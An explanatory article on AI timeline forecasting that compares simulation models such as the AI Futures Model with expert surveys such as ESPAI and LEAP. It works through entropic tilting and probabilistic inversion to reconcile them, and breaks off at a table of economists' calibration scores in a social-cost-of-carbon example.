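# Combining model-based and expert-elicited forecasts of AI timelines

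## Two ways of forecasting when advanced AI will arrive

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when artificial intelligence reaches a defined milestone, such as fully automating coding or being able to do every human task better and more cheaply than people can. It gives the probability that AI will have reached the milestone by 2028, 2035, 2060 and so on, and it may leave some probability that AI never will.

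Forecasters produce timelines in two main ways. Some build a computer model of AI progress, run it many times under different assumptions and count how often the milestone falls in each year, which gives a model-based forecast. Others ask people who know the field for their probabilities, which gives an expert-elicited forecast. The two kinds of forecast often differ, and forecasters disagree about what to do when that happens.

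### Simulating many futures

A simulation model starts from quantities that nobody knows exactly, such as how much AI already speeds up programmers or how fast the supply of computing power will grow. The modeller assigns each quantity a probability distribution. The computer then picks a value at random from each distribution, works out the future that follows from those values, and records when the milestone arrives. Each simulated future is called a draw. After thousands of draws, the recorded dates form a distribution, and the share of draws that reach the milestone by a given year is the model's probability that it arrives by then. This procedure is called Monte Carlo simulation.

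A very small model is enough to show the mechanics. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, use one with three inputs. The authors belong to the AI Futures Project, a research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, and their milestone is the automated coder: an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. The inputs are today's coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies), the time in which the excess of uplift over 1 doubles, and the uplift that corresponds to an automated coder. If uplift is *u* today and *U* at the milestone, and the doubling time is *d*, the wait is

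*d* × log₂[(*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives, and a doubling time of five months for the amount by which uplift exceeds 1. That excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

Now suppose the doubling time is uncertain while the other two inputs stay fixed. The table below shows five draws. The five-month doubling time is Kokotajlo's, and the other four are invented for illustration.

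| Draw | Doubling time | Wait from August 2026 | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 months | 17 months | January 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 3 | 8 months | 34 months | June 2029 |
| 4 | 12 months | 51 months | November 2030 |
| 5 | 36 months | 153 months | May 2039 |

A quantile is the value below which a stated share of a distribution lies. In this example, the 50% quantile, or median, is June 2029, since two draws fall earlier and two later. A moment is an average taken over the distribution, such as the mean date. The mean here is March 2031, almost two years after the median, because the one very slow draw raises it. The probability of an event is also a moment, because it is the average of a quantity that equals 1 in the draws where the event happens and 0 in the rest. Three of the five draws reach the milestone by the end of 2029, so the model's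 probability of reaching it by then is 60%.

The person who built this toy model might suspect that a shortage of training data, which the model does not include, will slow AI progress. They might therefore give only a 45% chance that advanced AI will arrive by the end of 2029. That 45% is part of their all-things-considered forecast, meaning their final probabilities after allowing for what the model leaves out.

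The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) applies the same principle in a much more complex model. It simulates the automation of AI research inside a leading company in three stages. The first ends with the automated coder. The second covers improvements in research taste, which is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them, and ends with a superhuman AI researcher that makes human researchers obsolete. In the third, AI systems improve themselves, reaching superintelligence within months in some simulation runs and stalling in others until more computing power becomes available. A feedback loop connects the stages, since better AI speeds up research, which in turn produces better AI. The model also includes supplies of computing power and human labour, whose growth may slow as chips, investment or energy run short. It measures progress in effective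 compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by a factor for software efficiency.

When the automated coder arrives depends on how much effective compute it requires, which nobody can observe in advance. The original version of the model inferred this requirement from time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the length of coding task, in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes at a given rate of success. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues added two more anchors, coding uplift and the revenue of the leading AI company. Each author chooses their own values for the inputs and their own weights for the three anchors, so the same equations produce three forecasts, one for each author. The anchors gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging, but this agreement is limited evidence because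 the same people chose the inputs for all three anchors.

Those choices greatly affect the forecast. Only some of the inputs rest on data, and the AI Futures Project describes the others as intuitive guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the original version. Changing one of them, which governs whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Part of the change came from new measurements of time horizons. Another part came from Kokotajlo's own judgement, because he was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three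 years to one. A model-based forecast therefore already contains a good deal of expert opinion about the inputs, though not about the date itself.

### Asking experts

A questioner can ask for a timeline by fixing a year and asking for a probability ("how likely is advanced AI by 2040?") or by fixing a probability and asking for a year ("by what year is advanced AI 50% likely?"). Both answers are points on the same curve of cumulative probability over time, so a consistent respondent would give the same timeline either way.

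Real respondents give different forecasts depending on how the question is framed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this in the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, while the other half gave years for fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. The survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" as unaided machines being able to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The fixed-probability group put a 50% chance of this at 17 years away, and the fixed-year group put it at 34.

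Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked a different group of respondents about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the 50% date was 2116. Grace and colleagues do not treat such answers as reliable, and they point out that the respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

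The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 as an attempt to do better. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: 119 AI policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments) and to some 1,400 members of the American public. About once a month, panelists answer five or six questions, each with written criteria for how it will resolve. When the answer is a quantity, they usually give their 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles.

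Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys. They can also win prizes for accuracy under proper scoring rules, which give forecasters their best expected score when they state what they really believe. Differences between the experts who agree to join and those who don't are still a source of error. Staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of the people on the institute's target list but only 8% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues weight the answers to correct for such imbalances and find that the aggregate results hardly change.

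*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes in a review of the field that expert surveys suffer from framing effects, selection bias and anchoring (the influence of a number the respondent has just seen). Surveying the same people again may help separate real changes of mind from noise, but it does not correct a bias that the whole panel shares from the start.

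### How far apart the forecasts are

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP panelists gave their most recent dates for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The table compares the experts' answers with the August 2026 forecasts of the three AI Futures authors. The authors' forecasts are all-things-considered, so they already include each author's adjustments to the model's output.

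| Forecaster | Milestone | Early quantile | Median | Late quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | January 2027 (10%) | November 2027 | April 2030 (90%) |
| Halstead | Automated coder | January 2027 (10%) | January 2029 | January 2050 (90%) |
| Lifland | Automated coder | June 2027 (10%) | January 2030 | October 2070 (90%) |
| LEAP experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2039 (25%) | 2050 | 2065 (75%) |

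Superforecasters on the panel gave a slightly earlier median than the experts, 2047.

The two forecasts are for different milestones, so the twenty-year gap between their medians does not reflect disagreement alone. An automated coder has to replace the programmers at one company. LEAP's AGI has to be on sale and outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The first could easily exist for years before the second. The AI Futures forecast also assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so it leaves out any delay governments might impose.

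The LEAP dates are also conditional. Panelists gave the year in which they expect AGI, assuming that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that it exists. The median expert gives that assumption an 80% probability, so someone who held the median view on both questions would put the probability of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%.

Different definitions probably do not explain the whole gap. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) moved their forecasts earlier and gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, a milestone much closer to LEAP's, will arrive before 2028.

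The modellers also disagree among themselves. In August, Kokotajlo was 90% sure that an automated coder would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland thought this only slightly more likely than not. Their 90th percentiles were forty years apart, although both used the same equations.

### Why forecasters want to combine them

Anyone planning for the arrival of advanced AI needs a single set of probabilities, and each method supplies something the other lacks.

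A model produces detailed and consistent forecasts. Each draw is a complete history, in which the automated coder, the superhuman researcher and superintelligence arrive in an order that follows from the same assumptions about computing power and research. An analyst can pick out the draws in which coding is automated before 2030 and see how long superintelligence takes in them. A panel would have to answer that as a separate question, and its answers to separate questions may not be consistent with each other. A model also makes the reasoning visible. The AI Futures Project gives this as a main reason for modelling, and adds that a reader who disagrees with an input can change it and see how the forecast changes.

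Experts know about things that the model omits. When the AI Futures Model came out in December 2025, its median for the automated coder with Lifland's inputs was late 2030. Lifland's all-things-considered median was mid-2032, and Lifland moved the 90% quantile from 2062 to 2085, mainly because of undiscovered mistakes in the model and possible data shortages. Lifland allowed for mistakes because of experience with the group's previous model, which had given a median of December 2028 for a similar milestone. Lifland had adjusted that date to 2030 and later judged that the adjusted date looked more accurate.

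Kokotajlo, by contrast, mostly accepted the model's date but gave some weight to an intuition that favored an earlier one. How far to defer to outside experts is equally unsettled. The AI Futures Project prefers to work out its own view because it sees nothing close to a consensus among experts and doubts that most of them have thought much about forecasting AGI.

There are five main views on what to do with the two kinds of forecast. One is to reweight the model's simulated futures until they agree with the experts' stated probabilities. Another is to use the experts' judgements to set the model's inputs. A third is to average the two distributions. A fourth is to give more weight to whichever forecasts, or simulated futures, best match what has happened since. The fifth is to keep the two forecasts separate, because a reader who sees only the combined curve cannot tell whether its width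 comes from uncertainty that everyone shares or from disagreement between people who are each fairly sure.

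## Reweighting simulated futures to fit experts' probabilities

Suppose a model gives advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, while a panel of experts gives it only 20%. A forecaster who trusts the panel on this point can reweight the model's simulated futures, keeping all of them but changing their probabilities. Futures in which advanced AI arrives by the end of 2030 lose probability and the others gain it, until the first group's total probability falls from 50% to 20%. Many sets of weights would give 20%, and entropic tilting picks the set closest to the model's original distribution.

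The argument for reweighting is that models and experts are good at different things, so a model can supply the futures while experts judge how likely they are. A model can generate thousands of consistent futures, which no expert could write out. But the probabilities it gives them depend on partly guessed inputs and on equations that leave things out. Experts can allow for something the equations omit, such as a shortage of data or a change in the law, without having to model it.

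Expert judgement enters forecasts whether or not forecasters use a formal method to include it. *Expert judgement and uncertainty quantification for climate change* (2016) makes this point about climate projections, and argues for combining judgement with numerical models formally so that other people can reproduce the result. The same argument applies to AI timelines. Lifland chose a later median for the automated coder than the model gave, but that adjustment did not determine how the probability of superintelligence by 2035 should change. Reweighting the draws determines that change, along with the change in every other quantity that can be calculated from them.

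### Changing one probability

For example, a model might produce 1,000 equally likely simulated futures. Advanced AI arrives by the end of 2030 in 500 of them, between 2031 and 2040 in 300, and later or never in 200. The experts give a 20% probability of arrival by the end of 2030 and no other forecast.

To reduce the total probability of the early draws from 50% to 20%, the forecaster multiplies the probability of each by 20/50, or 0.4. The total for the remaining draws must rise from 50% to 80%, so the forecaster multiplies the probability of each by 80/50, or 1.6. The new distribution is 20% by 2030, 48% for 2031–2040 and 32% later.

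The experts' statement would also fit a distribution of 20/70/10 or 20/10/70, but the forecaster has no reason to prefer either, since the experts didn't say how the later 80% divides. The 48/32 split keeps the model's own ratio of three draws in 2031–2040 to every two later ones.

### Deriving the weights

The general method works for any number of expert statements, whether they are about probabilities or averages. *Forecasting Using Relative Entropy* (Robertson, Tallman and Whiteman, 2002) brought it into economic forecasting.

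Let *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*<sub>*N*</sub> be the *N* draws, each with starting probability 1/*N*. Let *g*(*x*) be the quantity the experts judged, and *m* the value they gave for its average. For a probability, *g* equals 1 in the draws where the event happens and 0 in the others. In the example, the event is arrival by 2030 and *m* is 0.2. If there are several expert statements, *g* and *m* are lists with one entry per statement.

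The forecaster looks for new weights *w*ᵢ that minimise

Σ *w*ᵢ ln(*N* *w*ᵢ)

while satisfying two conditions: the weights add up to 1, and Σ *w*ᵢ *g*(*x*ᵢ) = *m*. The sum to be minimised is the relative entropy of the new weights from the old. *N* *w*ᵢ is the factor by which draw *i* has gained or lost probability, so if nothing has changed every logarithm is zero and so is the sum.

Lagrange's method turns this into a problem without conditions, by attaching a multiplier to each of them:

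Σ *w*ᵢ ln(*N* *w*ᵢ) − λ·[Σ *w*ᵢ *g*(*x*ᵢ) − *m*] − μ[Σ *w*ᵢ − 1].

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each weight is zero:

ln(*N* *w*ᵢ) + 1 − λ·*g*(*x*ᵢ) − μ = 0.

Solving for *w*ᵢ gives a constant times exp(λ·*g*(*x*ᵢ)), and since the weights must add up to 1,

*w*ᵢ = exp(λ·*g*(*x*ᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(λ·*g*(*x*ⱼ)).

The second derivative, 1/*w*ᵢ, is always positive, so this is a minimum. With several statements, λ·*g* stands for λ₁*g*₁ + λ₂*g*₂ + ⋯.

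What remains is to find λ. With λ at zero all the weights are equal, and the average of *g* is whatever the model gave. Raising λ raises that average, at a rate equal to the variance of *g* under the current weights. Newton's method uses this rate to decide how far to move. The computer works out the current average *ḡ* and variance *V*, replaces λ by

λ + (*m* − *ḡ*)/*V*,

recalculates the weights and repeats. With several statements *V* becomes a matrix of variances and covariances, and the computer multiplies by its inverse instead of dividing.

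In the example, *ḡ* starts at 0.5 and *V* at 0.25, so the first step takes λ to (0.2 − 0.5)/0.25 = −1.2. This lowers the probability of arrival by 2030 to 23.1%. The second step takes λ to −1.377 and the probability to 20.2%, and the third takes λ to −1.386 and the probability to 20.0%. The exact value of λ is ln(1/4), because each early draw gets a quarter of the weight of each later one (0.4 against 1.6).

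In *Fully Flexible Views*, a paper on investment portfolios, Meucci (2010) points out that the computer has to find only one number for each expert statement, however many simulations there are. It can therefore handle a very large set of them without rerunning the model.

### How far the forecast has moved

The relative entropy in the example is 0.2 × ln 0.4 + 0.8 × ln 1.6, which is 0.193. Tallman and West (2022), in *On Entropic Tilting and Predictive Conditioning*, offer a way to interpret this number. Suppose someone thinks the future is equally likely to come from the model's distribution or the reweighted one. If it really comes from the reweighted one, seeing the outcome will raise the logarithm of the odds on that distribution by 0.193 on average. An increase of that size turns even odds into about 55 to 45. A single arrival date would therefore be weak evidence about which forecast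 was better, even though 50% and 20% look far apart.

Another measure is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted draws that would be as informative as the reweighted set. The usual formula is 1/Σ *w*ᵢ². Here 500 draws have a weight of 0.0004 each and 500 have 0.0016. The squares add up to 0.00136, so the effective sample size of the 1,000 draws is about 735. It falls as the experts' targets move away from the model. In one of Tallman and West's invented examples, raising the three quartiles of a forecast by 5%, 15% and 20% gave an effective sample size of about 70% of the draws. Raising them by 15%, 25% and 50% reduced it to about 17%.

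A low figure is a sign that the model and the experts disagree, but it doesn't show which is right. Robertson and colleagues found that heavily distorting a model sometimes made its forecasts more accurate and sometimes did not.

### Matching several quantiles

Suppose the experts also give advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. Together with their earlier statement, this sets the probabilities of the three periods at 20%, 30% and 50%. The forecaster divides each of these by the model's probability for that period and multiplies the weight of each draw in the period by the result, which is 0.4 for the early draws, 1 for the middle ones and 2.5 for the late ones.

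| | Model | Experts: 20% by 2030 | Adding: 50% by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 2031–2040 | 30% | 48% | 30% |
| After 2040 or never | 20% | 32% | 50% |
| Relative entropy from the model | 0 | 0.193 | 0.275 |
| Effective size of 1,000 draws | 1,000 | 735 | 613 |

We can also use the table to check that tilting finds the closest distribution. The final column meets the 20% condition too, so it was a candidate at the earlier stage, but its distance from the model is 0.275, compared with 0.193 for the middle column. Tallman and West prove that the difference, 0.082, is exactly the relative entropy of the final column from the middle one. Likewise, any other set of weights that meets the 20% condition has a distance from the model equal to 0.193 plus its distance from the tilted distribution, so none can be closer.

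If all the quantiles are for the date of a single milestone, the forecaster doesn't need Newton's method. The quantiles fix the probability of each range of dates, so the forecaster multiplies the weights of the simulated futures in each range by a single factor to match that probability. Clark and Mertens (2025), in *Entropic Tilting of Forecasts to SPF Histograms*, give a short proof that this minimizes relative entropy. (The SPF is the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose members state probabilities for ranges of growth, inflation and unemployment.) Relative entropy is the sum of two parts, one from changes in the probabilities of the ranges and one from changes in the relative weights inside each range. The experts' quantiles fix the first part, and the second is zero if the relative weights inside each range stay the same.

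Reweighting suits the way people give AI timelines. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that respondents to the large surveys of AI researchers each give only three points on a probability curve, so analysts have to choose a curve to join them. Reweighting takes the shape of the curve from the model instead. For instance, the LEAP panel's median answers about AGI divide the future into five ranges with a 20% probability each: up to 2039, 2040–2050, 2051–2065, 2066–2099, and 2100 or later (including never). A forecaster whose model simulates the same milestone could apply these probabilities directly.

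As experts give more quantiles, their statements approach a complete distribution. *Incorporating Views on Marginal Distributions in the Calibration of Risk Models* (2014) extends the method to that case, so an expert can specify the whole distribution of one quantity while the model supplies the rest.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed the same rule in the 1960s for how people should change their beliefs when an experience makes something more probable without making it certain, as when someone sees the colour of a cloth by candlelight. Jeffrey conditioning gives each possibility its new probability and leaves the probabilities conditional on that possibility unchanged. If the new probability of one range is 100%, the rule becomes ordinary conditioning, and *The Reweighting Principle in Statistical Mechanics* (2026) shows that this also minimises relative entropy. Filtering, which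 discards the draws that later events have ruled out, is an example of this extreme case.

### Fitting an average date

Experts might give an average waiting time instead of a probability. For simplicity, suppose that AI arrives after exactly 2 years in the early draws, 8 years in the middle ones and 20 years in the late ones. The model's average wait is then 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 20 = 7.4 years, while the experts' average is 10 years.

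Here *g*(*x*) is the waiting time, so a draw with a wait of *x* years gets a weight proportional to exp(λ*x*). The variance under the model is 46.4, so the first Newton step takes λ to 2.6/46.4, or 0.056. This overshoots slightly, giving an average wait of 10.4 years. The next step brings λ to 0.049 and the average to 10.0. Each extra year of waiting then raises a draw's weight by about 5%, and the distribution becomes 36/29/35. The relative entropy is 0.066, and 1,000 draws have an effective sample size of 872.

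Both numbers are milder than those for the 20% target, although the experts have again moved the date later. A few very late draws can raise an average a great deal, so a small shift of probability towards them is enough. For the same reason, averages are awkward targets for AI timelines. If AI never arrives in some of the draws, the average arrival date does not exist. Even when AI always arrives eventually, some distributions with long tails cannot be tilted to a new mean, as Tallman and West show. A finite simulation of such a distribution may still produce an answer, but that answer depends heavily on how late the latest draws happen to be. Probability and quantile targets avoid the problem, because for them *g* can only be 0 or 1.

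The choice of relative entropy as the measure of closeness hardly matters for probabilities of ranges. Jiang, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Data-Consistent Inversion with Multiple Push-forward Constraints*, prove that when the target is a full set of probabilities for one output, the same weights minimise every measure in a broad family that includes relative entropy. For an average, the choice does affect the answer, though not by much in this example. Minimising the squared changes in probability, each divided by the original probability, gives 35/31/34, while relative entropy gives 36/29/35.

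### Bounds, rankings and partial confidence

Exact targets imply a precision that expert forecasts rarely have. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, changing only the framing of the question moved the 50% date from 17 years away to 34. A forecaster who reweighted a model's simulated futures to match either figure exactly would also reproduce any error the wording had caused.

Relaxed entropic tilting replaces the exact target with a bound. If the experts say only that the chance of advanced AI by 2030 is between 15% and 30%, the distribution closest to the model's that satisfies this bound puts the chance at 30%, and the result is 30/42/28. A model that already gave 25% would not change. Bounds therefore favour the model's forecast, since a probability outside the experts' range moves only to the nearest edge.

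Tallman and West state that a forecaster can treat lower bounds as exact targets and get the same answer. That is true of a single bound that the model violates, but it may not hold when there are several. Suppose the experts say that the probability is at most 20% by 2030 and at most 75% by 2040, while the model gives 50% and 80%. Treating both limits as exact targets puts 20% on the period up to 2030, 55% on 2030 to 2040 and 25% on later dates, with a relative entropy of 0.206. Meeting only the 2030 limit gives 20/48/32, which has a lower relative entropy of 0.193 and still satisfies the 2040 limit, since the probability by then is 68%. The sign of λ shows the mistake. In the worse solution, the multiplier for the 2040 limit pushes the date earlier, but that limit can only justify pushing it later. The computer should set such a multiplier to zero.

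Meucci's version, called entropy pooling, avoids this difficulty by stating the bounds as inequalities. It also accepts rankings. An expert might be willing to say only that AI is at least as likely to arrive in 2031–2040 as by 2030. The distribution closest to the model's 50/30/20 that satisfies this ranking gives each of the two periods 39.7% and leaves 20.5% for later dates.

Meucci deals with partial trust in the experts by mixing the original and reweighted distributions. A forecaster with 50% confidence in the experts would average 50/30/20 and 20/48/32 to get 35/39/26. Tilting the model to a probability of 35% by 2030 gives the same result, because the weights for a single set of ranges change in proportion to the targets. So if several experts give probabilities for the same ranges, averaging their numbers and then tilting gives the same result as tilting to each expert separately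 and then averaging. This does not hold when experts give average dates instead of probabilities, or when they answer different questions.

### Fitting dates for several milestones

Reweighting on one milestone also changes the forecasts for other milestones. Suppose the same 1,000 draws also record when superintelligence arrives. It arrives by 2040 in 80% of the draws where advanced AI comes by 2030 and in 20% of the others, or 50% of all draws. Although the experts gave no forecast for superintelligence, reweighting the draws to match their 20% probability of advanced AI by 2030 lowers the probability of superintelligence by 2040 from 50% to 32%.

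Now the experts do mention it, and give 40%. The two targets are for different milestones, so they don't divide the draws into a single set of ranges and the simple multiplication no longer works. The forecaster can apply Newton's method to both at once or use iterative proportional fitting, an algorithm that statisticians have used since 1940 to make tables agree with known totals. It fits one target at a time and keeps returning to each:

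1. Multiply the draws to fit advanced AI by 2030. This gives 20% for that milestone, but 32% for superintelligence by 2040.
2. Multiply the draws with superintelligence by 2040 by 40/32 and the rest by 60/68. This gives 40% for superintelligence, but advanced AI by 2030 has risen to 23.5%.
3. Fit advanced AI again, then superintelligence again, and continue until both are right.

After each full round the probability of advanced AI by 2030 is 23.5%, then 20.8%, then 20.2%, and it settles at 20%.

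| | Model | Fitting advanced AI only | Fitting both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI by 2030, superintelligence by 2040 | 40% | 16% | 17.3% |
| Advanced AI by 2030, superintelligence later or never | 10% | 4% | 2.7% |
| Advanced AI after 2030, superintelligence by 2040 | 10% | 16% | 22.7% |
| Advanced AI after 2030, superintelligence later or never | 40% | 64% | 57.3% |

Each draw's final weight is the product of one factor for its advanced AI date and another for its superintelligence date, which is the exponential formula written as a multiplication. Jiang and colleagues prove that cycling through the targets in this way leads to the closest distribution to the starting one that meets the targets, provided the model's predictions cover the outcomes the targets require. Clark and Mertens point out that one round would have been enough if the model had treated the two milestones as independent.

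### What the weights imply about the model's inputs

Every draw comes with the inputs that produced it, so reweighting the draws also reweights the inputs. Engineers and risk analysts have used this technique, which they call probabilistic inversion, to find input distributions that nobody could have stated directly.

Kraan (2002), in *Probabilistic Inversion in Uncertainty Analysis and related topics*, illustrates probabilistic inversion with a model of a radioactive plume. The width of the plume at a distance *z* downwind is *A* × *z*ᴮ, where *A* and *B* are constants fitted to experiments. Experts can judge how wide a plume will be after 500 metres or 10 kilometres, but asking them for a probability distribution over *A* and *B* would be pointless because neither constant corresponds to anything they could measure. The analysts therefore asked for 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of the width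 at five distances, and looked for a joint distribution of *A* and *B* that reproduced the answers.

Usually many input distributions would fit the experts' probabilities. *Probabilistic Inversion of Expert Judgments in the Quantification of Model Uncertainty* (Kraan and Bedford) uses minimum relative information, also called minimum relative entropy, to choose one. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections about Antarctic ice sheet* (Fuller, Wong and Keller, 2017) applies probabilistic inversion to a simple ice-sheet model, using assessments from experts who disagree with one another.

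AI timeline models have inputs like Kraan's constants. Few people have a considered opinion about the input that controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, but many have one about when the automated coder will arrive. Robertson and colleagues similarly describe reweighting, or tilting, a forecast as equivalent to starting with a different prior distribution over the model's parameters.

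### Where reweighting fails

Reweighting can only redistribute probability among futures that the model has already simulated. If every draw reaches the milestone before 2060 and the experts put 10% on later dates, no weights can match that 10%, because there are no later draws to weight. Such gaps are hard to avoid when there are many targets. Clark and Mertens consider eight sets of ten ranges, which can combine in 100 million ways, far more than any ordinary simulation could cover. They calculate the weights as if every combination had a tiny probability, then report only the draws that exist. This lets the calculation run but adds no new futures. *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (Adrian, Giannone and colleagues, 2025), which combines economic scenarios, adds an artificial, deliberately broad "backstop" scenario to represent whatever the others leave out. This puts probability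 on the missing outcomes, but without the detailed history that made the model's draws useful.

Experts' targets may also contradict each other. The contradiction is obvious if a panel gives a milestone a 30% chance by 2030 and a 20% chance by 2040. Contradictions between milestones are harder to spot, especially when different people answered each question. Suppose that superintelligence never precedes advanced AI in the model, but the experts give advanced AI a 30% chance by 2035 and superintelligence a 40% chance by the same year. No reweighting of the draws can match both targets. Iterative proportional fitting never converges in this case, and the probability of superintelligence by 2035 ends up alternating between 30% and 40%. The procedure also shrinks the weight of every draw in which advanced AI arrives by 2035 and superintelligence does not, pushing it towards zero.

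Du, Kurowicka and Cooke warn in *Techniques for Generic Probabilistic Inversion* that when the targets are inconsistent, the algorithm may concentrate the weight on very few samples and fit some targets very badly. Their alternative, PARFUM, adjusts the current weights to fit each target separately, averages the results, and repeats. In this example it at least converges, giving 35% for both milestones. Neither group of experts proposed that compromise, and the forecaster would do better to go back and ask them about the contradiction.

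Even consistent targets can make a forecast depend heavily on a few draws. Suppose that 10 draws in 1,000 reach the milestone after 2060 and the experts put 20% there. Each of the 10 gets twenty times its original weight, and the effective sample size falls to 215. If the experts put 50% there, it falls to 40. The headline probability would still match the experts' figure, but any finer detail, such as how quickly superintelligence follows in the late futures, would come from ten simulated histories. Robertson and colleagues recommend checking the largest single weight against 1/*N* for this reason. Running the model a hundred times longer would fix the noise by supplying 1,000 late draws instead of 10, but the effective sample size would still be the same small fraction of the total, because those futures would still be improbable under the model.

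The most serious weakness, which is harder to detect, is that the reweighted forecast inherits from the model everything the experts did not mention. Clements (2016), in *Long-run restrictions and survey forecasts of output, consumption and investment*, gives the formula for normally distributed economic forecasts. When a forecaster imposes a new mean on one variable, the means of the others shift in proportion to their covariance with it. In the superintelligence example, the final weights preserve the strong association that the model assumed between the two milestones. The chance of superintelligence by 2040, given advanced AI by 2030, rises from 80% to 86%. The panel was not asked about that probability, and some members might reject it.

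Inheritance is harmless if the experts' reasons for doubting the model concern only the date. Jeffrey's rule makes the same assumption, that new evidence changes the probabilities of the ranges but not the relative probabilities within them. This assumption often looks doubtful for AI timelines. The builder of the five-draw toy model preferred a 45% chance of arrival by the end of 2029 to the model's 60% because training data might run short. Fitting the 45% multiplies the weights of the three early draws by 0.75 and those of the two late ones by 1.375. The median moves from June 2029 to November 2030, which may be a sensible date.

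But the doubling time is the only uncertain input in that model, so the weights can delay the milestone only by making slow doubling more probable. The average doubling time rises from 13 months to almost 16, and the expected coding uplift in August 2027 drops from 4.9 to 4.3. If the builder expected data to run short only after 2027, they may have had no doubts about the forecast for that year. To keep the near-term forecast unchanged, the forecaster would have to add the builder's expected uplift for 2027 as another target, or put the data shortage into the model.

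## Reweighting in practice: economic growth, central banks and AI scenarios

The clearest documented case of reweighting long-range simulations to fit experts' judgements concerns economic growth up to 2300. US regulators use the social cost of carbon, a dollar estimate of the damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide, to decide whether climate rules are worth their cost. Because carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long, the estimate needs projections of income two or three centuries ahead. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies recommended combining statistical models with formal expert judgement to make these projections. *The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021) describes how Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, did so.

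### Growth paths to 2300

The simulated futures came from a model by the economists Müller, Stock and Watson. It treats each country's income per person as the sum of a common frontier, set by the developed countries of the OECD, and that country's own deviation from it. They fitted the model to data on 113 countries from 1900 to 2017 and produced 2,000 equally likely futures, each with an income path for every country.

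Rennert and colleagues asked economists only about average income per person in the OECD, because nobody could give considered quantiles for 113 countries or say how their incomes move together. They then used the model to work out what the answers implied for the other countries. The ten economists included Daron Acemoglu, Erik Brynjolfsson, Robert Gordon and Chad Jones. In interviews of about two hours, they gave their 1%, 5%, 50%, 95% and 99% quantiles for 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. They saw historical growth data but not the model's projections, so the projections could not anchor their answers.

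### Scoring the economists

Before forecasting, the economists answered 11 questions whose answers the interviewers already knew. The questions were about quantities such as China's average growth rate from 1980 to 2017, the typical error in the US Congressional Budget Office's five-year forecasts, and the number of days it takes to enforce a contract in a low-income country. For each question, the economists gave 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles.

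Rennert and colleagues, who included Roger Cooke, turned these answers into weights using Cooke's classical model. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* describes how the World Health Organization also used this method to combine experts' estimates of the sources of foodborne disease. The classical model gives each expert two scores.

Statistical accuracy measures whether the true answers fall where the expert's quantiles imply they should. About 5% should fall below the lowest quantile, 45% between the lowest and the median, 45% between the median and the highest, and 5% above the highest. The score is a p-value, the probability that an expert with sound quantiles would miss these shares by at least this much by chance. To calculate it, the analyst multiplies the relative entropy of the observed shares with respect to the expected ones by twice the number of questions, then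 compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. On 11 questions, an expert with five true answers in each of the two middle ranges and one above the highest quantile scores 0.706. An expert with three in each middle range and five above the highest quantile scores about 0.001.

Informativeness is higher when an expert gives narrower ranges. It is the relative entropy of the expert's distribution with respect to a flat one covering everybody's answers. Doubling the width of the expert's 90% range roughly halves it.

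An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, unless statistical accuracy is below 0.05, in which case the weight is zero. The table gives the results from Rennert and colleagues' online appendix, with the products calculated.

| Economist | Statistical accuracy | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
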